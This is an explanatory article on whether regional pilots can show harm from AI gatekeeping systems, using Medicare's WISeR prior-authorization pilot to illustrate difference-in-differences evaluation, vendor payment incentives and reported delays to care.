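# Regional pilots of AI decision systems as evidence of harm

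## The question and the comparison behind it

An AI gatekeeper is an AI system that decides, or helps decide, whether a person gets a service, payment or benefit. Health insurers use these systems to judge whether a treatment qualifies for payment, and welfare agencies use them to judge who qualifies for support. Some decide routine cases alone, while others only advise the official or clinician who decides.

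Governments often introduce a gatekeeping system in some regions before others. Officials can then argue that if people in the pilot regions fared no worse than people elsewhere, the system did no harm. Whether this comparison can reveal delayed care, worse health or deaths depends on what exactly began on the start date, which regions went first and what anyone measured afterwards.

### Medicare and prior authorization

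Much of the evidence concerns Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. It had 69 million members in August 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, 2025). Members can stay in traditional Medicare (also called Original or fee-for-service Medicare), where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, or join a private plan under Medicare Advantage. Private plans now cover 35 million people, 55 percent of those eligible (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, *Medicare Advantage in 2026*, 2026).

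The two arrangements differ sharply in their use of prior authorization, which requires a provider, such as a doctor or a hospital, to get the payer's approval before giving a service or else face a review before being paid. Insurers use it to avoid paying for treatment that patients do not need, but it also creates paperwork, delays, and sometimes refusals of treatment that patients did need. KFF, a health policy research organization, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that 99 percent of Medicare Advantage members need prior authorization for some services. Providers sent in 1.7 requests per member in 2024, compared with about 0.02 in traditional Medicare.

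Medicare Advantage insurers refused 7.7 percent of those requests in whole or in part. Only 11.5 percent of the refusals were appealed, but about four in five appeals succeeded at least partly. KFF notes that a successful appeal can mean either that the insurer should have approved the request at the start or that the first request lacked a document. In both cases, the patient may have waited for care that the insurer eventually covered. In traditional Medicare, the provider can resubmit a refused request, called a non-affirmation, so a refusal there may also become an approval later. A review system can therefore harm patients through delay even if it ultimately turns away very few of them.

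The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 survey in which 70 percent of health insurers were using AI for prior authorization or planned to within three years. In January 2026 the government began using AI for prior authorization in traditional Medicare through WISeR, a pilot in six states.

WISeR belongs to the Innovation Center, the part of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS, the agency that runs Medicare) that tests new ways of paying for and delivering care. Congress set up the center to find ways to lower spending while preserving or improving the quality of care. Pilots with good results can be expanded nationwide, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted only four such expansions among 70 models tested.

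Pilots can run region by region partly because the law allows it. The statute behind the Innovation Center, which appears on the Social Security Administration's *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation* page, lets the health secretary limit a test to certain geographic areas. Trying a change on a limited group first also exposes fewer people to its faults. Another reason is practical. The companies that review requests in WISeR have to connect their systems to those of the regional contractors that process Medicare's claims, and CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) provided for one reviewing company in each claims region.

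A regional start gives evaluators a comparison group. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* page lists "comparison feasibility, service volume, and geographic diversity" among the grounds for choosing the states. According to the Congressional Research Service, CMS wanted to compare each pilot state with non-pilot states in the same claims region. Because CMS chose the pilot states deliberately rather than at random, they may differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

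### The counterfactual

If a gatekeeper lengthened a patient's wait, the wait would have been shorter without it. The outcome without the system is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because the same patients cannot both face the gatekeeper and not face it in the same month. Every estimate of harm therefore subtracts a guess at the counterfactual from the observed outcome, and is only as reliable as that guess.

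CMS has to make such a guess to pay its contractors. The companies in WISeR earn a share of the spending that their refusals prevent, but the regional claims processors were already refusing some claims before the pilot. CMS therefore uses the old refusal rate to estimate what would have happened without the pilot. If the processors used to refuse 3 percent of claims for a service, CMS cuts the savings it credits to the company by 3 percent.

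The simplest way to estimate what would have happened without a pilot is to take the region's figures from before the start date and assume that nothing else would have changed. Medicare's WISeR pilot shows how badly this can go. It covers skin substitutes, which are products for treating severe or chronic wounds. On the day it began, 1 January 2026, Medicare also changed what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) reports that CMS expected the payment change alone to cut spending on them by nearly 90 percent, and that they made up 83 percent of national spending on the pilot's services in 2024. Together, these figures imply that spending on the pilot's services would fall by roughly three quarters in a typical state even without the pilot, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute that entire drop to the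 pilot.

Another easy approach is to compare pilot regions with other regions on one date after the start. This avoids the problem of a national change, since every region has lived through it, but it treats every existing difference between regions as an effect of the pilot. KFF found that in 2024, before any pilot, traditional Medicare spent $202 per member on these services in Ohio and $748 in Oklahoma. Comparing two states that far apart after the start date would show a large gap that the gatekeeper did not cause.

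### Difference-in-differences, worked through

The standard remedy, difference-in-differences, uses both comparisons at once. It takes the change in the pilot regions and subtracts the change in the comparison regions over the same period. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design, meaning one that looks for cause and effect where nobody assigned the treatment at random.

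Waiting time is a good example because people in the WISeR states have complained about delays. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reported that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. The figures below, invented for illustration, give the average number of days between a doctor's request for a treatment and the treatment itself.

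| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot region | 14 days | 35 days | +21 days |
| Comparison region | 15 days | 18 days | +3 days |

Waits rose by 21 days in the pilot region and by 3 days in the comparison region, which had no gatekeeper, perhaps because clinics everywhere were short of staff. Waits in the pilot region would presumably have risen by the same 3 days without the pilot, so its estimated effect is 21 − 3 = 18 days.

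In words: the estimate is (pilot region after − pilot region before) − (comparison region after − comparison region before). In symbols, write P₁ and P₂ for the pilot region's average before and after the start, and C₁ and C₂ for the comparison region's. Then

D = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁) = (35 − 14) − (18 − 15) = 18.

The same calculation can be rearranged to show the counterfactual. Adding the change seen elsewhere to the pilot region's old average gives P₁ + (C₂ − C₁) = 14 + 3 = 17 days, an estimate of what patients there would have faced without the gatekeeper. Subtracting this from the observed 35 days gives the same 18 days. A before-and-after comparison alone gives 21 days, which is too high because it includes the general rise. Comparing the two regions afterwards gives 35 − 18 = 17 days, which is too low because the pilot region started out one day faster.

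The guess of 17 days assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the pilot, average outcomes in both groups of regions would have changed by the same amount. The two groups can start at different levels, as they do here. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) pairs this with a second assumption, that nobody reacted to the pilot before it began. If doctors hurried patients through in the weeks before the start date, the "before" figure would be wrong.

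Real data show how much the comparison regions can matter. Neprash and Barnett published a study of WISeR's first six months in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026, and Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reproduces its raw figures. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 7 percent in the pilot states. Taken alone, that looks like a small effect. In the other states, though, the injections rose by 14 percent, so the raw difference between the two changes is 21 percentage points. (The study's own estimate of the relative fall is smaller, about 15 percent.)

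The 18 days in the example is an average over everyone counted in the region, including patients whose requests went through without delay. It could mean that every patient waited 18 days longer, or that four in five had no extra wait and the rest waited an extra 90 days. The four averages in the formula would be the same in both cases, although the second is probably much worse for some patients' health.

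A measured effect shrinks as researchers include more people whom the pilot could not affect, which is called dilution. According to KFF, the six WISeR states had 6.4 million traditional Medicare members in 2024, and about 207,500 of them used one of the pilot's services. If only those users could be harmed, the average harm across all 6.4 million members would be about a thirtieth of the average among users.

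### From "no worse" to "no harm"

Officials infer from regional comparisons that a program caused no harm. When CMS invited companies to run WISeR, it cited in support an earlier Medicare pilot of prior authorization for scheduled, non-emergency ambulance rides. CMS wrote that the pilot had "no adverse effect on quality of care or access to care", as measured by emergency service use, hospitalizations and deaths.

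Spelled out, an argument of this kind has four premises.

1. What the government switched on in the pilot regions is the AI gatekeeper.
2. The comparison regions show what would have happened in the pilot regions without it.
3. The estimate and its error margin suit the start dates and the number of regions.
4. The outcomes measured would have shown harm had there been any.

Conclusion: if outcomes in the pilot regions got no worse than elsewhere, the system did no harm.

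Each premise can fail by itself. The claim that the pilot switched on the AI gatekeeper, for example, is usually incomplete, because other changes start on the same date, such as a new duty to ask permission, a new company to ask, and new forms. A regional comparison measures their combined effect. If a better online portal arrived at the same time and shortened some waits, it could hide delays that the software caused. A botched launch could make sound software look harmful.

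A mistaken counterfactual can completely hide a real harm. Suppose a new clinic was about to open in the pilot region and would have cut waits there by 5 days, while waits elsewhere rose by 3. If the gatekeeper added 8 days, waits in the pilot region would also rise by 3. The difference-in-differences estimate would be zero, even though patients would be waiting 8 days longer than they would have without the gatekeeper.

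An estimate of zero with an error margin of ten days either way is compatible with a ten-day delay, so "no significant difference" would describe the data accurately but be a poor reason for reassurance. The number of regions also matters. Patients in one state share hospitals, state policies and local shortages, so a million patients in six states provide much less independent information than a million scattered at random. Start dates matter because the formula above handles two groups and two periods. Baker and colleagues consider that case well understood, but warn that researchers' practice can become ad hoc beyond it.

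The premise about outcomes can fail even when the statistics are perfect. A patient who waits an extra month for a back injection has a month of pain, which may never appear in a hospital record and will almost certainly not appear in a death rate. A study that counted only deaths would correctly find no effect on deaths but would miss that pain. Counting services is also limited, because a count doesn't show whether the care was needed. *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, the University of Minnesota's release on the *JAMA* study, states that the research could not determine whether the care people went without was needed. Averages can also hide harm. CMS expects prior authorization to spare some patients unnecessary and risky procedures, and it may well do so. If the same system delays necessary care for others, the average may not change, and "no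 harm" would then mean only that the gains offset the losses.

A researcher who reports that waits rose by 18 days has to defend the premises about what began on the start date, the comparison regions and the error margin, but not the one about outcomes, because the harm appeared in the outcome measured. An official who reports that nothing got worse has to defend all four. If one of them fails, the gatekeeper may still be harmless, but the pilot is not good evidence that it is.

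## What a pilot switches on: Medicare's WISeR

Through WISeR, CMS introduced four changes at once in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington: a requirement to seek approval, private companies to review the requests, AI software to help those companies decide, and a method of paying them that CMS describes as novel.

### States, dates and services

The pilot officially began in all six states on 1 January 2026, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. According to CMS, the companies took requests only from 5 January, and only for treatment on or after 15 January. Nobody in the pilot states needed approval for the first two weeks, so an evaluator who starts counting on 1 January will slightly understate the effect.

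The first-year list has 13 services. Most treat pain or problems of the nerves and spine: steroid injections near the spinal nerves, bone cement for fractured vertebrae, fusion of neck bones, keyhole surgery on arthritic knees, and several kinds of nerve stimulator. The list also includes treatments for incontinence and impotence, and skin substitutes. Skin substitutes are included only in states with an active regional coverage rule for them, so the pilot does not cover the same care everywhere.

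CMS picked services that it considers prone to waste or fraud and that already had published coverage rules. It left out emergencies, care that hospitals give only to inpatients, and services that patients could not safely wait for. These exclusions protect patients, but they also limit what a good result would show, because CMS may add other services later. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Among them, EFF found a planning document from June 2025 with ideas for later years, including air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans. If the pilot showed that people can safely wait for a knee operation, it would not follow that they can safely wait for chemotherapy.

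### The route of a request

A doctor or clinic sends the request and supporting medical records either to the reviewing company or to the regional claims processor, which forwards them. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company normally has three days to answer, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.

- If the company approves it, the approval lasts 120 days, and Medicare pays the later claim as long as the rest of the paperwork is in order.
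- If the company refuses it, the provider can resubmit as often as it likes and ask to speak to a clinician at the company. It can also treat the patient anyway, receive a denial of payment, and appeal against that.
- If the request has missing or invalid details, the company can dismiss it without looking at medical need, and the provider starts again.
- If the provider never asks, it treats the patient and sends the bill. The claims processor holds the claim, the company asks for the records, and the provider has 45 days to send them. The company then decides within three days whether Medicare should pay.

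Since April 2026 a company can also approve some of the procedures in a request and refuse others.

Delays under WISeR are harder to measure because doctors can choose not to request prior authorization. If a doctor skips the request, the patient waits no longer than before, but the doctor risks not being paid. Clinics that can't afford that risk make their patients wait for a decision. Two people in the same town with the same back problem can therefore have quite different experiences of the pilot.

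Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. AI may still influence refusals, because it can sort the requests that clinicians see and suggest an answer. EFF cites research showing that AI recommendations often sway human decisions, and adds that little is known about the systems these companies use. CMS also lets companies refuse a request because of technical errors, so a refusal may not be a medical judgment.

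From July 2026, providers also no longer have to request approval if they have sent at least ten requests in an assessment period and had 90 percent of them approved. This removes the providers with the best approval records from the pilot, so a rise in the refusal rate late in the year could be due entirely to their departure.

### Which comparisons the design allows

If waits grow faster in the six states than elsewhere, the cause could be the approval requirement, the software, or one badly run company. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison, and WISeR provides only the one in the top row of this table.

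| The charge | The comparison it needs | Available in WISeR? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted prior authorization harms patients who previously needed no approval | Pilot states against states without the requirement | Yes, if the other states are a good guide |
| Software harms patients more than human staff doing the same review | States where staff apply the same rules to the same services without AI | No |
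| One company harms patients more than another | Two companies in one state, or one company in several | No |

Evaluators can compare the pilot with no prior authorization because traditional Medicare did not ask for advance approval for most of these services, and still does not outside the six states. The baseline includes some review, since claims processors were already checking some claims before or after paying them.

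Medicare also has prior authorization programs that don't use WISeR's companies. Hanson (2026) notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that prior authorization already applied to a short list of care, including certain hospital outpatient procedures and recurring ambulance rides. But the programs review different care, because CMS kept services on that list out of WISeR to avoid duplication. They also pay reviewers differently. Medicare covers the claims processors' costs of reviewing, while WISeR's companies get a share of the savings. If WISeR refused more requests than the older programs, the reason could be the software, the pay or the kind of treatment. CMS could have isolated the software's effect by asking staff at the claims processors to run prior authorization for the same 13 services in a few more states.

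Comparing companies fails for a simpler reason: each has a state to itself. Hanson places Genzeon in New Jersey, Zyter in Arizona, Virtix Health in Washington and Innovaccer in Ohio. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists companies and states in matching order, which puts Cohere Health in Texas and Humata Health in Oklahoma. If Washington's patients do worse than Arizona's, the cause could be Virtix, or Washington's doctors, hospitals, mix of services or local coverage rules. CMS had originally planned one company for each claims region, so one would have covered both Oklahoma and Texas, and another both Arizona and Washington. Evaluators could then at least have checked whether the same company produced similar results in two states.

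Testing the whole package still makes sense for deciding whether to extend WISeR nationwide, because CMS would be extending the package and officials need to know its overall effect. But a finding that WISeR did no harm would not by itself show that AI review did no harm.

According to EFF, about a month before the launch, Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and that there had been no time for full testing with doctors. The company said it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready. CMS kept the start date. If Innovaccer followed its plan, Ohio began the pilot with an approval requirement but no refusals, and averaging Ohio with the other five states would understate the effect of AI-assisted refusals.

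Yet providers in Ohio filed some of the most bitter complaints in the records. In March 2026 one wrote that cases had been waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number, the code that links a decision to the later claim. The claims processor should produce it in 24 to 36 hours. Other providers described patients crying in pain while they waited. An algorithm's assessment of the treatment probably did not cause these delays.

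### How the companies earn their fee

The package also includes the companies' pay, and the formula contains an estimate of what would have happened without the pilot, which evaluators can check. A company earns money only when a request it refused never becomes a paid claim. For each such refusal, CMS takes the average amount Medicare recently paid for that service in the state, excluding the patient's share. It then discounts that amount for the processor's earlier denial rate, measured on 2025 claims, and pays the company 25 percent of what remains.

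Take 1,000 refusals of a service for which Medicare pays $2,000 on average, with an old denial rate of 3 percent.

1,000 × $2,000 = $2,000,000

$2,000,000 × (1 − 0.03) = $1,940,000

$1,940,000 × 0.25 = $485,000

CMS then adjusts the fee for quality. EFF found in CMS's data reporting guide that a low score reduces the fee by only 5 to 10 percent, so a company with the worst score would still earn about $436,500.

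Under this calculation, the company gets credit for preventing 970 services out of 1,000 refusals. That is right only if nearly every refused patient would otherwise have gone ahead with the treatment. Some would not have, because people get better, change their minds, move to a private plan, or die. CMS concedes part of the problem in a footnote to the guide, where it writes that the amount any specific claim would have cost without WISeR "is unknown".

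The guide's definitions add two more gaps. A new approval cancels the company's fee only if the same provider resubmits the same request within 120 days. If the patient gets approval through a different clinic, CMS treats that as a new request, and the old refusal can still earn a fee. The same applies if the first clinic tries again after five months and succeeds. In both cases, Medicare can pay for the treatment as well as the company's fee for the earlier refusal.

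Difference-in-differences avoids this by counting treatments instead of refusals. Suppose Medicare paid for 10,000 of these services in the pilot state the year before launch and 9,500 the year after, while the number in a comparison state stayed at 10,000. The estimated effect is 500 fewer services, worth $1 million. CMS's formula gives 970 fewer services and $1.94 million. The company's $485,000 is a quarter of that figure but nearly half of the $1 million actually saved.

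The formula can also underestimate the reduction, because some doctors will stop proposing a treatment once they need approval for it. If the number of services in the pilot state fell to 8,000, difference-in-differences would show 2,000 fewer services, while the formula would still give 970. A count of refusals would miss the other 1,030 patients, since they never received one. The fall in steroid injections that Neprash and Barnett measured includes such patients as well as those a company turned down.

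EFF argues that the formula rewards companies for refusing care. CMS replies that it audits decisions, pays only once per patient however many times a provider resubmits, makes the companies bear the cost of reviewing resubmissions, and takes the fee back if an appeal succeeds. These safeguards make a careless refusal less profitable, but most of them depend on somebody contesting it. Few refusals in Medicare Advantage lead to an appeal. Providers may well contest more refusals in WISeR, because resubmitting is easier than appealing, but companies still profit most from a patient who gives up after one refusal. Audits are that patient's main protection. Software paid for in this way may refuse more often than the same software would under a flat fee, but this is hard for an evaluator to check because no pilot state uses a flat fee.

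### The first year in the records

Most of what the public knows about the first months comes from the EFF lawsuit. A second release ran to over 800 pages, according to *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). It contained letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March, and Hanson reported their contents.

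| State | Company | CMS's complaint in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days |
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent to providers or patients, according to CMS's letter of 27 February |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal due on 5 January, then on 5 February after an extension, and still not open by that date |
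| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No letter among those released |
| Texas | Cohere Health | No letter among those released |

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and told CMS that it had dealt with most causes of the backlog. Zyter replied that it had joined about a month after the others, that its technical faults had not affected its medical reviews, and that by 28 February it was meeting its deadlines. The release includes no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment.

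CMS had said before the launch that companies without a working portal would face consequences, so the letters are also evidence that it was doing its job as a regulator. In its public answers to providers, CMS defends the pilot itself. It expects most requests to be answered within 72 hours, wants software to approve as many as possible immediately, and argues that fewer unnecessary procedures will mean less pain, bleeding and infection.

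The pilot caused all 23 days of the wait for a decision letter in New Jersey. No comparison group is needed to show this, because without the pilot there would have been no letter to wait for. How much the wait delayed treatment depends on when the clinic had a free appointment. If the next one was three weeks away, a letter that took 23 days may have delayed treatment by two days. If the clinic had a place the following week, the delay was more than two weeks. The letters to the companies don't mention appointments, and Hanson notes that they do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

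Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Medicare Advantage insurers refuse 7.7 percent. The gap is too large to ignore, but it does not show that Virtix was wrong. The insurers' figure covers all kinds of care, while CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected that much of their use was wasteful. Providers new to the process probably also made more paperwork mistakes, and the total includes refusals for missing documents. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many patients received the treatment a few weeks later. Judging Virtix would require independent clinicians to review a sample of its refusals without knowing its decisions. CMS says that it audits decisions, and publishing the results would help more than any regional comparison.

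The most detailed figures on waiting times come from Washington State. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, presents an April 2026 survey of 16 hospitals by the state's hospital association. Patients were waiting four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two. In the University of Washington's hospitals and clinics, answers to prior authorization requests took 15 to 20 days on average, and almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections.

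Those figures have weaknesses. Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the pilot, and hospitals that dislike the extra paperwork supplied the numbers. The report's text describes the four to eight weeks as the time to win approval, but its table describes it as the time to complete the procedure. The University of Washington's "before" figures are one day for an urgent approval and three days for a standard one, even though most of these services needed no approval then. They match the deadlines that the senator's report attributes to CMS, so they may be targets rather than measurements.

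The survey also has no comparison group. If clinics in Oregon also slowed down in early 2026, some of Washington's extra weeks of waiting would have happened without the pilot. But a general slowdown is very unlikely to have doubled or quadrupled waits just as the pilot began, and the 15 to 20 days spent waiting for an answer would account for much of the increase. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the pilot delayed treatment in those 16 hospitals, but weak evidence of how long the delay was across the state. It did not measure patients' health.

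In February, Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington, sought a steroid injection for severe back pain. Virtix refused the request on 4 March, and approval came on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the application. In the meantime he could not drive or leave the house. Tahir reported that Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drove two and a half hours to his clinic for his usual injection and learned that he now needed approval. He had to make the trip again about a month later.

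No control group is needed to see that the pilot caused Curry's wasted journey. Cases like these can prove that a kind of harm exists even when it affects too few people to show up easily in a regional average. But they come from people who complained, and patients whom the pilot spared a useless injection have no reason to call a reporter. An evaluation would have to estimate how many of those patients there are.

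### The evaluation and the votes in Congress

CMS hired the research company Mathematica to evaluate WISeR in December 2025, a month before the launch. The contract is worth up to $12 million and could run until February 2033, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. A separate contract with another research company, Westat, covers running and monitoring the pilot and is worth about twice as much. CMS had announced the six states in June 2025, so Mathematica had no say in choosing them. It also had only a few weeks before the launch to collect any new information on patients' pain or waiting times.

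In the one paragraph on evaluation in its request for applications, CMS promises an independent study of cost and quality, which may include surveys, interviews and site visits, but names no comparison group. EFF lists the evaluation contract among the records it obtained, but CMS does not appear to have published a design that specifies the comparison states, the outcomes and how much worse they would have to get to count as harm. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Democrats concerned about delays to care had written to CMS.

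Neprash and Barnett's study in *JAMA* gives a comparative estimate of how often patients received the services, but not of delays, illness or deaths. It covers six months in which Ohio's portal opened late, Arizona's patients went weeks without decision letters, and no provider had yet earned an exemption. The effect in 2027 could be smaller if the companies have fixed their systems by then, or larger if they have learned to refuse more.

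WISeR may not run in 2027. In June 2026 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or similar programs in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left WISeR running. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution by Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, to repeal the pilot. The vote followed a Government Accountability Office finding that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress first.

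That law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut off the pilot's funding, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. If the pilot ends this winter, Mathematica will have about one year of data on a program that CMS designed to run for six years. The first three months of that data will cover a period of backlogs, missing letters and a portal that did not open on time.

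## Whether other regions show what would have happened

Difference-in-differences can show how WISeR affected patients in the six pilot states only if their outcomes would have followed the same trend as those in the comparison states without the pilot. There are specific reasons to doubt this assumption.

### Parallel trends, stated exactly

Roth and colleagues write the assumption in terms of potential outcomes, meaning the outcomes a region would have with the policy and without it. Let Y₁(0) be a region's average wait before the start date and Y₂(0) its average wait afterwards, where the 0 means that there is no pilot. E stands for an average over regions. Parallel trends is then

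E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | pilot] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | comparison]

Evaluators can observe everything on the right-hand side of the equation, because the comparison regions had no pilot. The left-hand side includes Y₂(0), the wait the pilot regions would have had without the pilot. Nobody can observe that wait, so no test can confirm the equation.

The parallel trends assumption can hold if a government chose regions because waits there are always long, but not if it chose them because waits there had begun to climb. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American divorce law, where the assumption rules out states having made divorce easier because their own divorce rates were already rising.

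Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, splits the estimate into parts:

true effect = D + φ − δ

D is the difference-in-differences estimate. φ is any change that people in the pilot regions made before the pilot started because they expected it, and δ is the extra change that those regions would have had without it. In the earlier example, D was 18 days. If waits in the pilot region would have risen by 10 days more than elsewhere without the gatekeeper, it added only 8 days. If they would have risen by 18 days more, it added nothing. Fenaroli proves that without some limit on φ and δ, the data are compatible with any effect, in either direction. Evaluators therefore need reasons from the history of the particular pilot to think that φ and δ are small.

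### States with unusually high use

Governments often start pilots where a problem looks worst. When a region's use of a service is high in one year, part of the excess is lasting and part is temporary. The temporary part, perhaps caused by one prolific clinic that later closes, tends to fade by itself, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Fenaroli models this with a job-training program that admits workers whose recent earnings were low. The same arithmetic applies to a medical service. Suppose a government picks pilot regions based on their 2024 figures, when their treatment rates were temporarily 8 per 1,000 members above normal. If half of the excess fades each year, it is 4 in 2025 and 2 in 2026. With 2025 as the "before" year, the regions would show a fall of 2 per 1,000 in 2026 even without a pilot. If the government had instead picked regions with unusually long waits,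 the same fading would shorten waits and could hide delays that the pilot caused.

Levin-Scherz describes the WISeR states as having "chronically high rates" of the targeted procedures. KFF's figures don't support that for the six states together, which had 19.3 percent of traditional Medicare's members in 2024 and 19.7 percent of the people who used the services. Chronic differences also wouldn't distort a comparison with other regions, since only temporary ones fade. A temporarily high rate is a more serious concern for single states. Arizona had 43 users per 1,000 members, against 32 nationwide and 24 in Washington, so an evaluation of Arizona alone would need to show that its rate had been high for years.

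Roth and colleagues warn that choosing comparison states with the same past rates as the pilot states, as the evaluators of Medicare's ambulance pilot tried to do, can bias the results. If pilot states normally provide 40 treatments per 1,000 members and other states 30, an evaluator who chooses comparison states that provided 40 last year will pick states that had an unusually high year. As those states fall back towards 30, the pilot states will seem to have gained up to 10, even though their rate has not changed.

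### Other changes on 1 January 2026

Difference-in-differences subtracts out Medicare's nationwide change in payment for skin substitutes only if the change affected pilot and comparison states by the same amount. In 2024 Medicare paid an average of $1,470 per square centimeter for these products. Since January 2026 it has paid $127.28 for most uses, so spending could fall most in the states that had spent the most.

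According to KFF, spending on skin substitutes in 2024 was $674 per member in Oklahoma, $143 in Ohio and $310 nationally. If the new rate cut spending by 90 percent everywhere and WISeR had no effect, spending would fall by about $607 per member in Oklahoma, $129 in Ohio and $279 nationally.

| | Fall in the state | Fall nationally | Apparent effect of WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | $607 | $279 | $328 saved per member |
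| Ohio | $129 | $279 | $150 of extra spending per member |

An evaluator could compare percentage changes instead, since a 90 percent fall is the same in both states. But Abadie and colleagues point out that trends cannot be parallel in both percentages and dollars, so the evaluator has to know which is right. Neither is right here, because a single national rate cuts higher prices by more in both dollars and percentages. The average price per service ranged from $14,600 to $34,900 among the six states. If the lowest and highest prices both fell to $2,000, the drops would be 86 percent and 94 percent.

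Evaluators can avoid most of this by leaving skin substitutes out or analyzing them separately. Counting patients instead of dollars also helps, because skin substitutes dominated spending but went to only about 9 percent of the people who used WISeR services nationally. Patient counts could still be affected, since clinics that earn a tenth as much from a product will probably use less of it. CMS also withdrew regional rules that were due to start on the same day and would have sharply limited which products Medicare covers. An evaluator who had planned around those rules would have to start again.

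Private plans also changed in January, which spoils an otherwise attractive comparison between traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage patients in the same pilot state. Undark (2026), a science magazine, reported that new time limits on prior authorization decisions took effect that month for most public-sector health plans. Insurers had also pledged to require approval for fewer services by 2026. If the new limits shortened waits in the private plans, WISeR would look worse than it was.

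### Clinics that act early and patients who move

CMS announced the pilot states in June 2025, which gave clinics six months to prepare. If a clinic that normally gives 100 steroid injections a month brings forward 20 from January to December, it gives 120 in December and 80 in January, a fall of 40, although no patient has gone without. A longer baseline, such as the two years Neprash and Barnett used, reduces the error, but January would still be 20 injections below normal.

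According to the University of Minnesota, the estimated fall in injections was about 21 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and about 9 percent in the second. The university suggests that clinics and companies were sorting out a new process, or that doctors were learning what the reviewers wanted. A rush of patients having their injections early would produce the same pattern. Comparing injections in the pilot states with those in other states late in 2025 would show whether there was such a rush.

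Even a clear rise in December would be ambiguous, because, as Fenaroli shows, early reactions and diverging trends look the same in data from before the start. The announcement date helps separate them. Clinics could hardly rush to beat a pilot that nobody had announced, so a divergence before June 2025 must have some other cause. Fenaroli uses the time between announcement and start to study Medicare's prescription drug benefit, which began two years after it was announced. People put off buying medicines until the coverage started, which lowered the "before" figure and made the benefit's effect on spending look too large. The conclusion that spending rose still held, but smaller errors of other kinds would be enough to overturn it.

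Patients can also leave the group that evaluators count. Members choose between traditional Medicare and private plans each autumn, and their choices take effect on 1 January, the day WISeR began. Traditional Medicare shrank from 37.8 million members in 2019 to 33.1 million in 2024. If 40 of 1,000 members receive injections and 200 healthy members leave for private plans, the rate rises from 40 to 50 per 1,000 without any change in care. If more healthy people leave in the pilot states than elsewhere, the effect could hide a real fall in treatment.

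State borders cause a similar problem. A patient in Vancouver, Washington, might have an injection across the river in Portland, Oregon, to avoid the approval step. Evaluators who count treatments by clinic would record one fewer treatment in Washington and one more in Oregon, so the gap between the states would widen by two even though the patient was treated. CMS's plan to compare pilot states with others in the same claims region makes this more likely, because many of those states are neighbors. Evaluators can largely avoid both problems by listing the members who lived in each state before the announcement and tracking them wherever they are treated, though treatment under private plans is harder to trace.

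### Changes in the comparison states

Clinics outside the pilot may change their behavior because of it. A national chain of pain clinics might write one set of stricter instructions for all its doctors, and doctors elsewhere might expect CMS to extend WISeR to their state. If treatment fell in the comparison states for these reasons, the estimate of the pilot's effect would be too small. This probably mattered little for injections in early 2026, because their use rose outside the pilot.

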